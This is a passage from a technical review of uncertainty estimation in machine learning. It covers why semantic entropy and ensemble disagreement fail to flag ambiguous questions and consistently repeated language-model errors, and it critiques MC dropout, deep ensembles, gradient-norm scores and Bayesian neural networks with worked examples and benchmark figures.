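The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of possible answers grows. With a thousand possible answers, a model could have an entropy of 1.03 and still give the right one a probability of about 90%, with the rest spread over the other 999. The minimum loss would then be only about 0.11. Open-ended questions often have many possible answers, so high entropy guarantees less for them than in the hormone example.

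Low entropy can't guarantee low loss, as model B shows. The second theorem instead limits how often models like B can go wrong. Take model B's entropy, 0.13, as the cutoff for "low". Any answer distribution below the cutoff puts at least 97% on its top answer. If that answer is wrong, the right one has at most 3%, and the log loss is at least 3.51. Now suppose the model's average loss over all questions is 0.2. Confident errors can then make up at most 0.2/3.51, or 5.7%, of all questions, since any more would push the average above 0.2. If 80% of questions get low-entropy answers, at most 7.1% of those answers are wrong. In general,

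share of low-entropy answers that are wrong ≤ *L* / [−log(1 − γ) × P(low entropy)]

where *L* is the average log loss and γ is the smallest top probability that the cutoff allows, here 0.97.

So the second theorem is useful only if the model already does well on average. If *L* were 1.5 and 40% of the answers had low entropy, the limit would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. Calculating *L* also requires knowing the right answers, and the limit applies only to the population of questions over which *L* is averaged. Both theorems concern the exact *p*, but ten samples give only a rough estimate of it.

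### Questions with several right answers

The guarantees no longer hold when several answers may be right. Suppose *p* is (0.5, 0.5). If both answers are equally right, *p* equals *p\** and the divergence is zero. If only one is right, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. The entropy is 0.69 in both cases, and any other score that depends only on *p* is also unchanged.

Tomov and colleagues prove the general version. For any predicted distribution *p* over *K* answers, the true distribution could be *p* itself, which makes the error zero, or it could put all its probability on the answer that is least likely under *p*. That answer has a probability of at most 1/*K* under *p*, so the error would be at least log *K*.

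Mutual information in an ensemble has the same problem. If three models are each certain of a different answer, their mutual information is log 3, the maximum for three models. But their average prediction is an even three-way split, which is exactly right if the three answers are equally good.

The difficulty comes from not knowing how ambiguous a question is. If someone knew that two answers were equally right, they could treat high entropy as a good sign, because an even split would have no error while a 97/3 split would have a divergence of 1.08. For other questions high entropy is a warning, and *p* doesn't show which kind of question it is.

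Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions with estimated true answer distributions (*p\**), MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553). They reworded each question to ask for one answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" To estimate *p\**, they counted Wikipedia passages that contained both a keyword from the question and an accepted answer, and had a language model confirm that each passage stated the fact. The counts for the fire triangle were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so *p\** is close to an even three-way split. Two other text collections gave similar distributions and final results.

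They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as an instruct model, which has had further training to follow instructions. They estimated *p* from 30 answers per question. The comparison set was TriviaQA, whose questions have one right answer. Their measure, concordance, is the chance that the question with the higher score also has the higher divergence. It works like AUROC, with 0.5 for guessing, but compares sizes of error where AUROC compares right with wrong. The ranges below cover all six models:

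| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA\* | MAQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Mutual information, three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

Every score did much worse on the ambiguous questions, and the ensemble fell from about 0.86 to the level of guessing. Iterative prompting checks whether a model changes its answer after seeing a wrong one in the prompt. It also declined, although its inventors designed it for questions with several answers. The probes fell less because they started lower. The theorems don't cover probes, so the evidence about them is only experimental. Results were somewhat better on AmbigQA\* than on MAQA\*, and Tomov and colleagues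 attribute much of this difference to the many questions in AmbigQA\* that have almost no ambiguity.

The gap was wider for larger models. From the 1-billion to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often doesn't know any of the answers and guesses widely, so its spread indicates ignorance. They suggest that a large model knows more of the answers, so more of its spread comes from the question having more than one answer.

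### Error and Bayesian uncertainty

All these results depend on treating KL(*p\**‖*p*) as epistemic uncertainty. This measures how wrong a prediction is, which can differ greatly from how much information the predictor lacks.

In the previous section's example, the forecaster predicts 50% heads for an untossed coin. If the coin is fair, the divergence is zero, as it would be if the forecaster knew the coin was fair. If the coin is two-headed, the divergence is 0.69. The mutual information is 0.193 in both cases, because the forecaster's knowledge is the same. It is the average of the divergence over all the coins the forecaster considers possible. The Bayesian quantity is therefore the error a forecaster should expect given their beliefs, while Tomov and colleagues measure the error that actually occurs. The two agree on average if the beliefs are right.

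The impossibility result therefore isn't limited to scores that take little compute. An exact posterior wouldn't identify the actual error either, because the truth can differ from anyone's beliefs about it. A score can still be useful if it rises and falls with the error across many questions, and the proof doesn't rule this out. The experiments, however, show that this correlation is weak on ambiguous questions.

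The definition also counts some harmless behaviour as error. Suppose a model always answers "Elsa" when asked to name one princess in *Frozen*, which is correct. Wikipedia's mentions give Anna a probability of 0.33, but Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to any accepted answer the model never produces. The divergence is therefore about 0.9, which is worse than model A's error on the insulin question. This case is common, since Tomov and colleagues found that instruct models had almost no entropy on most questions, including ambiguous ones. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that a language model with unlimited data would reproduce Wikipedia's frequencies.

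So the concordance figures for instruct models partly reflect that they don't match how often people mention things, which few users care about. This explanation fits the base models less well, because their answers stay more varied and they still reached only 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA\*.

### The argument that these scores are clustering

Chen and colleagues raise an objection that applies even to questions with one right answer. It runs in four steps:

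1. Most uncertainty scores for language models work by clustering, which means sorting items into groups by similarity.
2. The clustering is unsupervised, so it uses no information about which answers are right. It can measure how tight and well separated the groups are, but it can't tell whether a group matches reality.
3. Language models sometimes give the same wrong answer again and again.
4. Those answers form one tight group, so the scores report low uncertainty and the errors go undetected.

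The first step clearly applies to semantic entropy, which explicitly groups answers. It also reasonably describes a second family of scores, which measure the similarity between every pair of answers and build a graph from the results. The eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix then give a continuous version of the number of groups.

The case for P(True) is weaker. Chen and colleagues plotted the activations of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, on one set of questions and found that answers with high P(True) occupied a separate region from those with low P(True). They conclude that the score clusters the model's beliefs. But almost any quantity readable from activations will divide them into regions. That includes the output of a probe trained on marked answers, yet Chen and colleagues exempt such probes, along with ensembles and token entropy.

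The conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison with clustering. Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups of answers. If a model gives answer X nine times and answer Y once, the score is 0.33 whether X or Y is right. Token entropy has no clustering step, but it doesn't depend on which answer is right either, so it has the same problem even if it is left out of the category.

Consistency does predict correctness in practice, as the AUROC of 0.790 shows, but Chen and colleagues argue that easy cases dominate such averages. For example, suppose all right answers have zero entropy, and of 100 wrong answers, 70 have positive entropy and 30 are perfectly consistent, so their entropy is also zero. The AUROC is 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.85, which most papers would report as a success, but no threshold can reject any of those 30 without also rejecting every right answer.

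Both sides can be right, because the second theorem of Tomov and colleagues gives conditions under which consistency does predict correctness. Each question must have one right answer, and the model's average loss must be low on questions of that kind. The connection to truth then comes from the model's training, not from the score. Consistency is also a better guide when wrong answers differ from one another, as they often do when there are many ways to be wrong. We can't check any of these conditions by looking at the spread, and Chen and colleagues are right that the spread can't reveal an individual error that the model makes consistently.

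### How common consistent errors are

How much this argument matters in practice depends on how many errors are consistent. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied cases in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, and found that their frequency stays level or rises as models get larger. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, quotes that paper's AUROC for semantic entropy, which was 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on the rest. The frequency is the more important finding, because the 0.46 follows almost by definition from selecting errors with no spread.

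Some of these errors persist across changes to the question as well as resampling. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that change with the prompt from errors that persist across prompts. It gives a medical example in which Llama3-8B-Instruct repeatedly chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. Because the model kept giving the same answer, the spread among its answers gave no hint of the error.

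Spread is a weak sign of error on questions that attract common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test of such questions, with five samples per question. Average entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), as expected, but the difference was too small to be much use. The AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

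Results were similar on difficult science questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples for each case. In the worst result on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, agreement was high on 77% of entries, and 48% of those were wrong. Althoubi identifies the model as GPT-4.1 but cautions that members of a graduate course ran the experiments separately and didn't log the model versions. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29.

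Further training seems to make errors more consistent. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), over 68% of instruct models' confident errors persisted through ten resamplings. Among answers with confidence of at least 0.95, agreement between samples barely separated wrong answers from right ones, with AUROCs of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the final layer's token distribution did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, because the models still gave other tokens a little probability.

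Althoubi provides the cleanest evidence on the effect of reasoning, the long working-out that many recent models produce before they answer. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off using the same parameters, so differences in training can't explain the results. Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question matched. (If five wrong answers are A, A, A, B and B, 8 of the 20 ordered pairs match, giving 0.4.) Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests, with a median increase of 0.13. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The probability also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

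Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. Users of such a model will see fewer errors, but they will be able to detect a smaller proportion of them from spread. Token probabilities aren't a safe substitute. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but less likely when it was on.

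The problem also occurs in more capable models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of questions with hallucinated answers scored zero because all their samples fell into one group.

That 99% probably overstates how many errors were truly consistent. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity instead of entailment, and two financial summaries that differ in one figure score as very similar. They also tried a version of entropy that keeps the degrees of similarity instead of forcing answers into groups. On the same GPT-5.4 samples, it raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 for the financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 for reading amounts from handwritten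 cheques, which shows that the answers did vary and that grouping had discarded the variation.

In small models, semantic entropy can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the reverse of the usual ranking. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found this in models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, though the test covered only 600 responses.

Several newer scores are designed to provide some information even when all the samples agree. Semantic energy replaces the probabilities of the groups with the model's raw numbers before the softmax, according to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). Pawar and colleagues combined token entropy with the variation in token probabilities across samples. Among questions whose samples formed one group, this score was typically higher for hallucinations than for sound answers on six of the seven sets. But between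 21% and 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the set, scored below the median for sound answers. In these cases, the model had given the same wrong answer each time, with high probability on nearly every token.

A second model may not make the same mistake as the first. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that a probe detects consistent errors better when it also draws on another model. This improvement is limited, because Ding found that confident errors recurred across models from different companies more often than chance would explain.

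## Disagreement among models as a stand-in for the posterior

Several models may disagree on a question that a single model would answer consistently. In Bayesian terms, each model is one hypothesis θ, so a collection of models might stand in for the posterior.

Disagreement among models would work as a stand-in for the posterior if the models were random draws from it. For the two coins described earlier, a draw is a possible value for the chance of heads. Draws for the new coin fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Draws for the tested coin, which landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, have a standard deviation of 0.05. The draws average 0.5 for both coins, but the coins are easy to distinguish by how much their draws disagree.

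If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss splits into two parts, much as its entropy does:

Var(*Y*) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The total is 0.25 for both coins. The second term, which measures disagreement, is 0.083 for the new coin and 0.002 for the tested one. Measuring disagreement by KL divergence from the average prediction gives the mutual information, which is 0.193 for the new coin and 0.005 for the tested one.

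If the models come from a random process other than sampling from the posterior, their disagreement measures how variable that process is. This may have little to do with how much uncertainty remains given the data.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step, which helps prevent overfitting. Developers normally stop using it after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times and measuring how much the predictions vary, a method called Monte Carlo dropout.

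They justified it by variational inference, which replaces a posterior that nobody can compute with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, *q*. The argument has four steps:

1. Start from a Bayesian model with an intractable posterior over its weights. They used a deep Gaussian process, which is a Bayesian model of an unknown function.
2. Choose the family *q*. A draw from *q* takes a fixed set of weight matrices and sets random columns to zero, which has the same effect as switching off units.
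3. Look for the fixed weights that minimize KL(*q*‖posterior). Apart from a constant, this divergence equals the expected value of −log P(data | θ) under *q*, plus KL(*q*‖prior).
4. Estimate the first term with one random draw per training example, and approximate the second by a penalty on the squared weights.

The result is the usual objective for training with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Anyone who has trained a network this way has therefore already carried out the approximation, and needs only some extra runs of the trained network to use it.

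Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the method with about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. An ordinary network confidently predicted an implausible value for a date far outside the training period. With dropout left on, the prediction was still implausible, but it varied enough between runs to indicate that it might be wrong.

The variational argument identifies the best member of the family, but the best member can still be far from the posterior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a network that only has to estimate the mean of some quantity. It has *d* units, each switched on with probability *p*, and its prediction is the sum of the weights of the active units. Training gives every unit the same weight, *w*, so the predictions have

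mean = *wdp*

standard deviation = *w*√(*dp*(1 − *p*))

and the standard deviation divided by the mean is √((1 − *p*)/(*dp*)). The data affect *w*, but *w* cancels out of this ratio.

With 100 units and *p* = 0.5, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 0.1. If the observations average 20, the standard deviation is about 2 after either ten observations or ten million, whereas a Bayesian posterior would become a thousand times narrower over that range. If the observations average zero, dropout gives no spread, even with only two observations.

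Osband and colleagues also prove, more generally, that for any network with a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty on its weights, duplicating the training data any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They call this lemma somewhat contrived, but it can have practical consequences. An agent that uses dropout draws to choose between two slot machines will keep playing the worse one at or above some minimum rate, however much experience it has.

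One reply is to let the data determine the dropout rate. In the example above, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the ratio from 0.1 to 0.01. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) describes a method that learns the rate during training. On images of handwritten digits, the learned rates fell to zero in the first two layers as the training set grew, but changed little in later layers. The decrease is in the right direction, but Osband and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees how quickly the approximation improves or how close it is to the exact posterior.

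Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that dropout changes the Bayesian model. On test problems with a known exact answer, dropout's posterior gave the true model zero probability. They also found that the multiple peaks in its predictions came from dropout's design, not from the true posterior.

### The Bayesian case for deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularized the method in 2017, and researchers often presented it as a non-Bayesian competitor to Bayesian methods.

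*Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2021) argues that averaging the predictions of networks trained from different starting points approximates Bayesian inference. An exact Bayesian prediction would average over every parameter setting, but researchers can evaluate only perhaps 10 to 100, so they should choose plausible settings that make different predictions. A large network's posterior has many separate peaks. Settings near the same peak tend to give nearly identical predictions, while training from different starting points usually leads to different peaks. Many standard approximations explore only one peak, so their extra samples add little.

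One test of ensembles as a stand-in for the posterior used a simple regression problem. The reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that converges on the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to the reference than variational inference with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. The variational method was overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data. In a larger study of image classifiers, which ran HMC on hundreds of specialized chips, ensembles again agreed with the reference much better than variational inference did.

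Wilson and Izmailov also answer objections to calling ensembles Bayesian. They argue that ensembles do have a prior, because weight decay is equivalent to a Gaussian one. They reply that most methods called Bayesian don't converge on the exact posterior either, when critics object that ensembles fail to do so as members are added. When there is enough data for the posterior to collapse to a single model, they add, an ensemble collapses too, but dropout does not.

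The case is convincing as a comparison with other approximations, but the image study compared average predictions. Two posteriors can give the same average prediction and very different mutual information, as in the two-coin example. An ensemble could therefore approximate the Bayesian prediction well even if the disagreement among its members is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The reply about priors also doesn't cover models with only one best setting of the weights, such as linear regression with weight decay. Every member of an ensemble will reach that setting if training runs to completion, so the members won't disagree, whether there are two data points or two million. The prior affects where the members end up but doesn't make them differ. Wilson and Izmailov accept that ensembles are often a poor approximation when the posterior has a single peak, and base their case on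 networks whose posteriors have many peaks.

Osband and colleagues show that a related problem can arise in small neural networks. They used eleven data points with *x* running from −1 to 1, where *y* was 5 at the last point and 0 at the others. The members of an ordinary ensemble fitted the data exactly and barely disagreed, even far outside that range. They also tried a bootstrapped ensemble, in which each member trains on a different random resample of the data. Its members disagreed widely to the right of the data, because only some resamples included the 5, but agreed almost completely to the left, where the nearby points were 0 in every resample.

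Their remedy is to add a different random function to each member's trainable network and keep that function fixed while training the sum to fit the data. The members then agree where there are data, but their fixed functions keep their predictions different elsewhere. Osband and colleagues prove that for linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure gives exact draws from the posterior, provided that each member also trains on a slightly different noisy copy of the data. Deep networks have no such guarantee, but the proof at least shows that the method is correct in a case where the posterior is known.

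### Ensembles of very large models

Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, and disagreement among them may then mean something different. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied random feature models, simplified networks in which only the last layer is trained. Each model has more random features (*D*) than training examples (*N*), so it can fit the training data exactly.

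The average of infinitely many such models is provably the same as one infinitely wide model. The variance among ensemble members is therefore the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model. It measures how much the prediction would change if the model were much larger, rather than how much it would change with more data.

The two questions can have related answers. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, then at an input *x*

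ensemble variance = *v*(*x*) × *C* / (*D* − *N* − 1)

where *v*(*x*) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process and *C* is the same for every input. The ensemble then ranks inputs exactly as a Bayesian would. But the scale depends on the size of the model. With 6 training examples, going from 200 features to 2,000 cuts the ensemble variance to about a tenth, while the Bayesian variance stays the same.

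For other kinds of features, even the ranking can be wrong. Dern and colleagues tested a model with 200 ReLU features, a common type, on 6 training examples and found that the ensemble variance differed substantially from the Bayesian variance across the range of inputs. Random feature models are only a rough guide to trained networks, but Dern and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the predictions of four image networks closely tracked those of one network four times as wide.

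Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that epistemic uncertainty also collapsed as real networks grew, from simple networks to vision transformers. Kirsch proposes that this happens because a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. For example, if small networks' predictions have a variance of 0.04 and each large network averages ten independent small ones, the variance among the large networks is only 0.004, even though the amount of data is the same. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large models into different sub-models, which supports this explanation.

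### How bias can look like noise

Even an ensemble that varied by the right amount would miss errors that all its members share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- Approximation error: even the best model of the chosen type differs from the truth.
- Estimation bias: limited data and techniques such as weight decay pull the trained model away from that best model in a systematic way.
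- Data uncertainty: a different sample of training data would have produced a different model.
- Procedural uncertainty: different starting weights or a different order of examples would have produced a different model.
- Distributional uncertainty: the model encounters data that differ from its training data.

The first four fit into a standard result in statistics, the bias-variance decomposition. For a prediction *m* of an outcome *y* at a given input, with squared loss,

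E[(*y* − *m*)²] = σ² + (*f* − *m̄*)² + Var(*m*)

Here *f* is the true mean of *y*, σ² is the variance of the noise, and *m̄* is the average prediction over all possible datasets and training runs. The middle term is the squared bias, which covers approximation error and estimation bias. The last term is the variance, which covers data and procedural uncertainty. Disagreement among models can estimate at most this last term.

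The missing bias also contaminates the estimate of noise. In the usual setup for regression, each network outputs a mean *m* and a variance *s*², and training minimizes

(*y* − *m*)² / (2*s*²) + ½ log *s*²

For a fixed *m*, the best *s*² is the average squared error, σ² + (*f* − *m*)². The network cannot separate the noise from the error in *m*, so the "noise" variance it learns includes both.

Suppose the true value at some input is 1, with no noise, and the members of an ensemble predict 0.4 on average, with a variance of 0.01. Their average squared error is 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate is then 0.37 and its epistemic estimate is 0.01, although the correct aleatoric value is zero. Anyone reading these estimates would conclude that more data or a better model would hardly help.

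Jiménez and colleagues produced this error in a simulation with one input, *x*, between 0 and 1. The true curve is sin(1/(5(*x* + 0.16)³)), and the noise has variance *x*⁴. The curve completes more than seven oscillations to the left of *x* = 0.4, where there is almost no noise. To the right, the curve is smooth but the data are very noisy. A good method should therefore give high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

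The ensemble had ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units. On the left, the networks failed to fit the oscillations. The ensemble's noise estimate there was far too high and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low, even though its predictions were least accurate there. With more data, the estimates of epistemic uncertainty kept falling, but the noise estimate on the left remained too high.

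To find out how much the predictions should have varied, they generated 20 separate datasets and trained ten networks on each. The variance across these 200 networks includes both data and procedural uncertainty. The table gives this reference variance, the epistemic variance from several methods, and the average bias in the predictions:

| | Variance, 100 examples | Variance, 500 examples | Bias, 100 examples | Bias, 500 examples |
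|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| HMC | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 | 0.129 |

The variances are in squared units, so we take their square roots to compare them with the bias. For the deep ensemble with 100 examples, the variance is 0.007 and its square root is 0.084, still well below the bias of 0.147. The dropout variance barely changed with five times as much data, which fits the objection by Osband and colleagues.

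With 100 examples, the ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance. Jiménez and colleagues explain that all the ensemble's members train on the same dataset, so they differ only because of the training procedure. When they removed data uncertainty from the reference, the two estimates were much closer. The bootstrapped ensemble's variance was also too low, even though bootstrapping is supposed to add data uncertainty. They found the same problems in a real dataset of taxi journeys, for which they trained 500 networks on 100 separate subsets.

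A Bayesian could object to this reference because it measures how predictions would vary over datasets that nobody collected, whereas a posterior depends only on the data at hand. The two often agree in simple cases. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the observed frequency of heads has a standard deviation of 0.05, almost the same as the standard deviation of the posterior for the coin's probability of heads. They may not agree for a neural network trained on 100 examples, so a gap between an ensemble and the reference doesn't prove that the ensemble is far from the posterior.

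The argument about bias doesn't depend on that comparison. A Bayesian would be properly uncertain on the left of the curve if their prior allowed for rapid oscillations. But a Bayesian whose prior made them very improbable could be as confidently wrong as the ensemble. That Bayesian would resemble the earlier forecaster who considered only chances of 1% and 99%.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias on held-out data and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Treating them as lower bounds suits ensembles and dropout, but their own HMC estimate was not a lower bound, since it was about fifty times the reference.

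### Tests of whether the two estimates are separate

If a method counts bias as noise, its aleatoric and epistemic estimates won't measure separate things. The main large-scale test is *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods and tested 18 of them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, so the entropy decomposition can give both estimates. For all twelve, the two estimates ranked the images in a similar order, with rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.99.

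Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images and models learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Part of the rest may arise because the two estimates can't be negative and add up to the total entropy, so both must be near zero whenever the average prediction is confident.

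Mucsányi and colleagues also tested each score against an outside measure. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used disagreement among the people who had labelled the images, and nearly all methods had rank correlations with it of between 0.37 and 0.46. For epistemic uncertainty, they tested whether scores were higher on corrupted images than on normal ones. The best score on this test measured distance from the training data and was unrelated to human disagreement. Its correlation with the ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15, so the two kinds of uncertainty could be estimated separately on these images, though not from the decomposition. However, the distance score had an advantage because they had trained their version of it on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its lead disappeared on more severe ones.

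The benchmark used image classifiers that are small by current standards. Later tests also found problems in other settings, such as the regression experiments above and the language-model ensemble that failed on ambiguous questions. The concept-bottleneck system described earlier separated the two estimates, but only with extra labels.

### Gradient norms for language models

Training several large language models is too expensive for most people, and dropout draws require a model trained with dropout. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) propose a score that needs only one unmodified model. They start from the Bayesian variance of an answer's probability, Var(*p*(*y* | θ)), where θ varies over the posterior. Two approximations reduce this variance to a quantity that is easy to compute.

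The first treats the probability as a straight-line function of the parameters near their trained values, θ\*. If *g* is the gradient, which lists how fast the probability changes with each parameter, then

Var(*p*(*y* | θ)) ≈ *g*ᵀΣ*g*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the posterior. It records how uncertain each parameter is and how the parameters vary together. For a model with billions of parameters, Σ is far too large to compute, and estimating it requires training data that developers rarely release.

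The second approximation, isotropy, assumes that all parameters are equally uncertain and vary independently. Σ is then a constant times the identity matrix, which leaves the squared length of the gradient, ‖*g*‖², multiplied by that unknown constant. A single backward pass, as used in training, computes the gradient. For an answer with several tokens, Grünefeld and colleagues take the gradient of the average token probability.

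The straight-line approximation covers only the neighbourhood of one parameter setting, so it ignores the other peaks of the posterior, which were Wilson and Izmailov's main reason for using ensembles. The approximation also affects the accompanying aleatoric estimate, *p*(1 − *p*), which assumes that the trained model's probability equals the Bayesian average. Under that assumption, *p*(1 − *p*) is the total variance, so it exceeds the aleatoric part by exactly the epistemic part and is accurate only when epistemic uncertainty is small. For the new coin, it would be 0.25, when the correct aleatoric part is 0.167.

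Isotropy is a larger problem because it discards the information about how firmly the data fix each parameter. If a model has one parameter for each of the two coins, equal to that coin's chance of heads, the gradient is 1 for both coins, so the score can't distinguish the new coin from the tested one.

It can also change which inputs rank as more uncertain. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1) for input A and (0.1, 0.2) for input B. The squared lengths are 0.10 and 0.05, so A seems more uncertain. But if the data have reduced the variance of the first parameter to 0.1 and left the second at 1, the variances are 0.019 for A and 0.041 for B, so B is more uncertain.

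Grünefeld and colleagues defend isotropy in two ways. First, estimating Σ from substitute data can be worse than assuming isotropy. They trained a small language model to classify messages from 20 online newsgroups and estimated Σ from single subject areas. Each estimate made the model look too certain about the subject it came from. The simple gradient score's ranking of messages had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the ranking based on all the data, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for the single-subject estimates. Second, they argue that in very large networks the data constrain only a small share of the directions in parameter space. The prior determines the rest, and the prior implied by weight decay is isotropic.

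On small classification problems where HMC was feasible, the score's rank correlation with the Bayesian variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. The correlation was high for the smallest networks, fell for medium-sized ones and recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters. Tests against a less exact reference gave similar results for networks of up to about 100 million parameters. The language models tested later have billions of parameters, so it is an extrapolation to assume the score is as accurate for them.

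They then measured how well the score predicted wrong answers from four language models. The average AUROCs were:

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The gradient method was 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives, but on factual trivia the gradient norm was barely better than guessing. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that factual errors need not involve uncertainty about the parameters. They may be right, since a model can firmly learn something false. But the approximations could also have failed at this scale, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations without a reference posterior for these models.

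The unknown constant also prevents comparisons between models. A classifier trained to predict correctness from the scores of three models did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, when applied to the fourth.

### Exact Bayesian neural networks

Much of this criticism compares approximations with the exact posterior over a network's weights, but that posterior has problems of its own, including the choice of prior. A person could believe a uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads, but hardly anyone has beliefs about a single weight among millions. Researchers usually choose a Gaussian distribution centred on zero because it is convenient, a choice that Jiménez and colleagues describe as quite arbitrary in large networks. Bayes' rule will still give coherent conclusions, but they will follow from beliefs that nobody holds.

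Another problem is the cold posterior effect. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues found that Bayesian networks often predicted better when the posterior was sharpened by raising it to a power greater than one and rescaling it. For the tested coin, squaring the posterior is the same as counting each of the 100 tosses twice. If the prior and likelihood were right, this overcounting should make predictions worse on average, so the improvement suggests that something in the model was wrong. Later work attributed much of the effect to training on altered copies of the same images, which makes it less clear that the prior was at fault. Models drawn from a sharpened posterior also disagree less, so predictions can improve while the disagreement becomes a less faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty.

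Jiménez and colleagues cite Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who found that epistemic uncertainty also collapses in larger Bayesian networks and considered this the opposite of what theory predicts. Approximations to the posterior may be partly responsible. In the Gaussian case that Dern and colleagues analysed, the ensemble's variance shrinks to zero as the model gets wider, while the exact Bayesian variance does not. It is hard to check whether the same is true of large trained networks because their exact posterior is intractable.

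HMC is the closest available substitute for the posterior, but its results also need careful interpretation. In the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, HMC with 100 examples had very high variance and predicted poorly. They attribute the high variance to a failure to learn the curve. The sampler may also not have run long enough to reach the posterior.

Bayesian neural networks can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues tested Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout on a two-dimensional example and on real datasets. Neither method gave high uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data, whereas Gaussian processes did.

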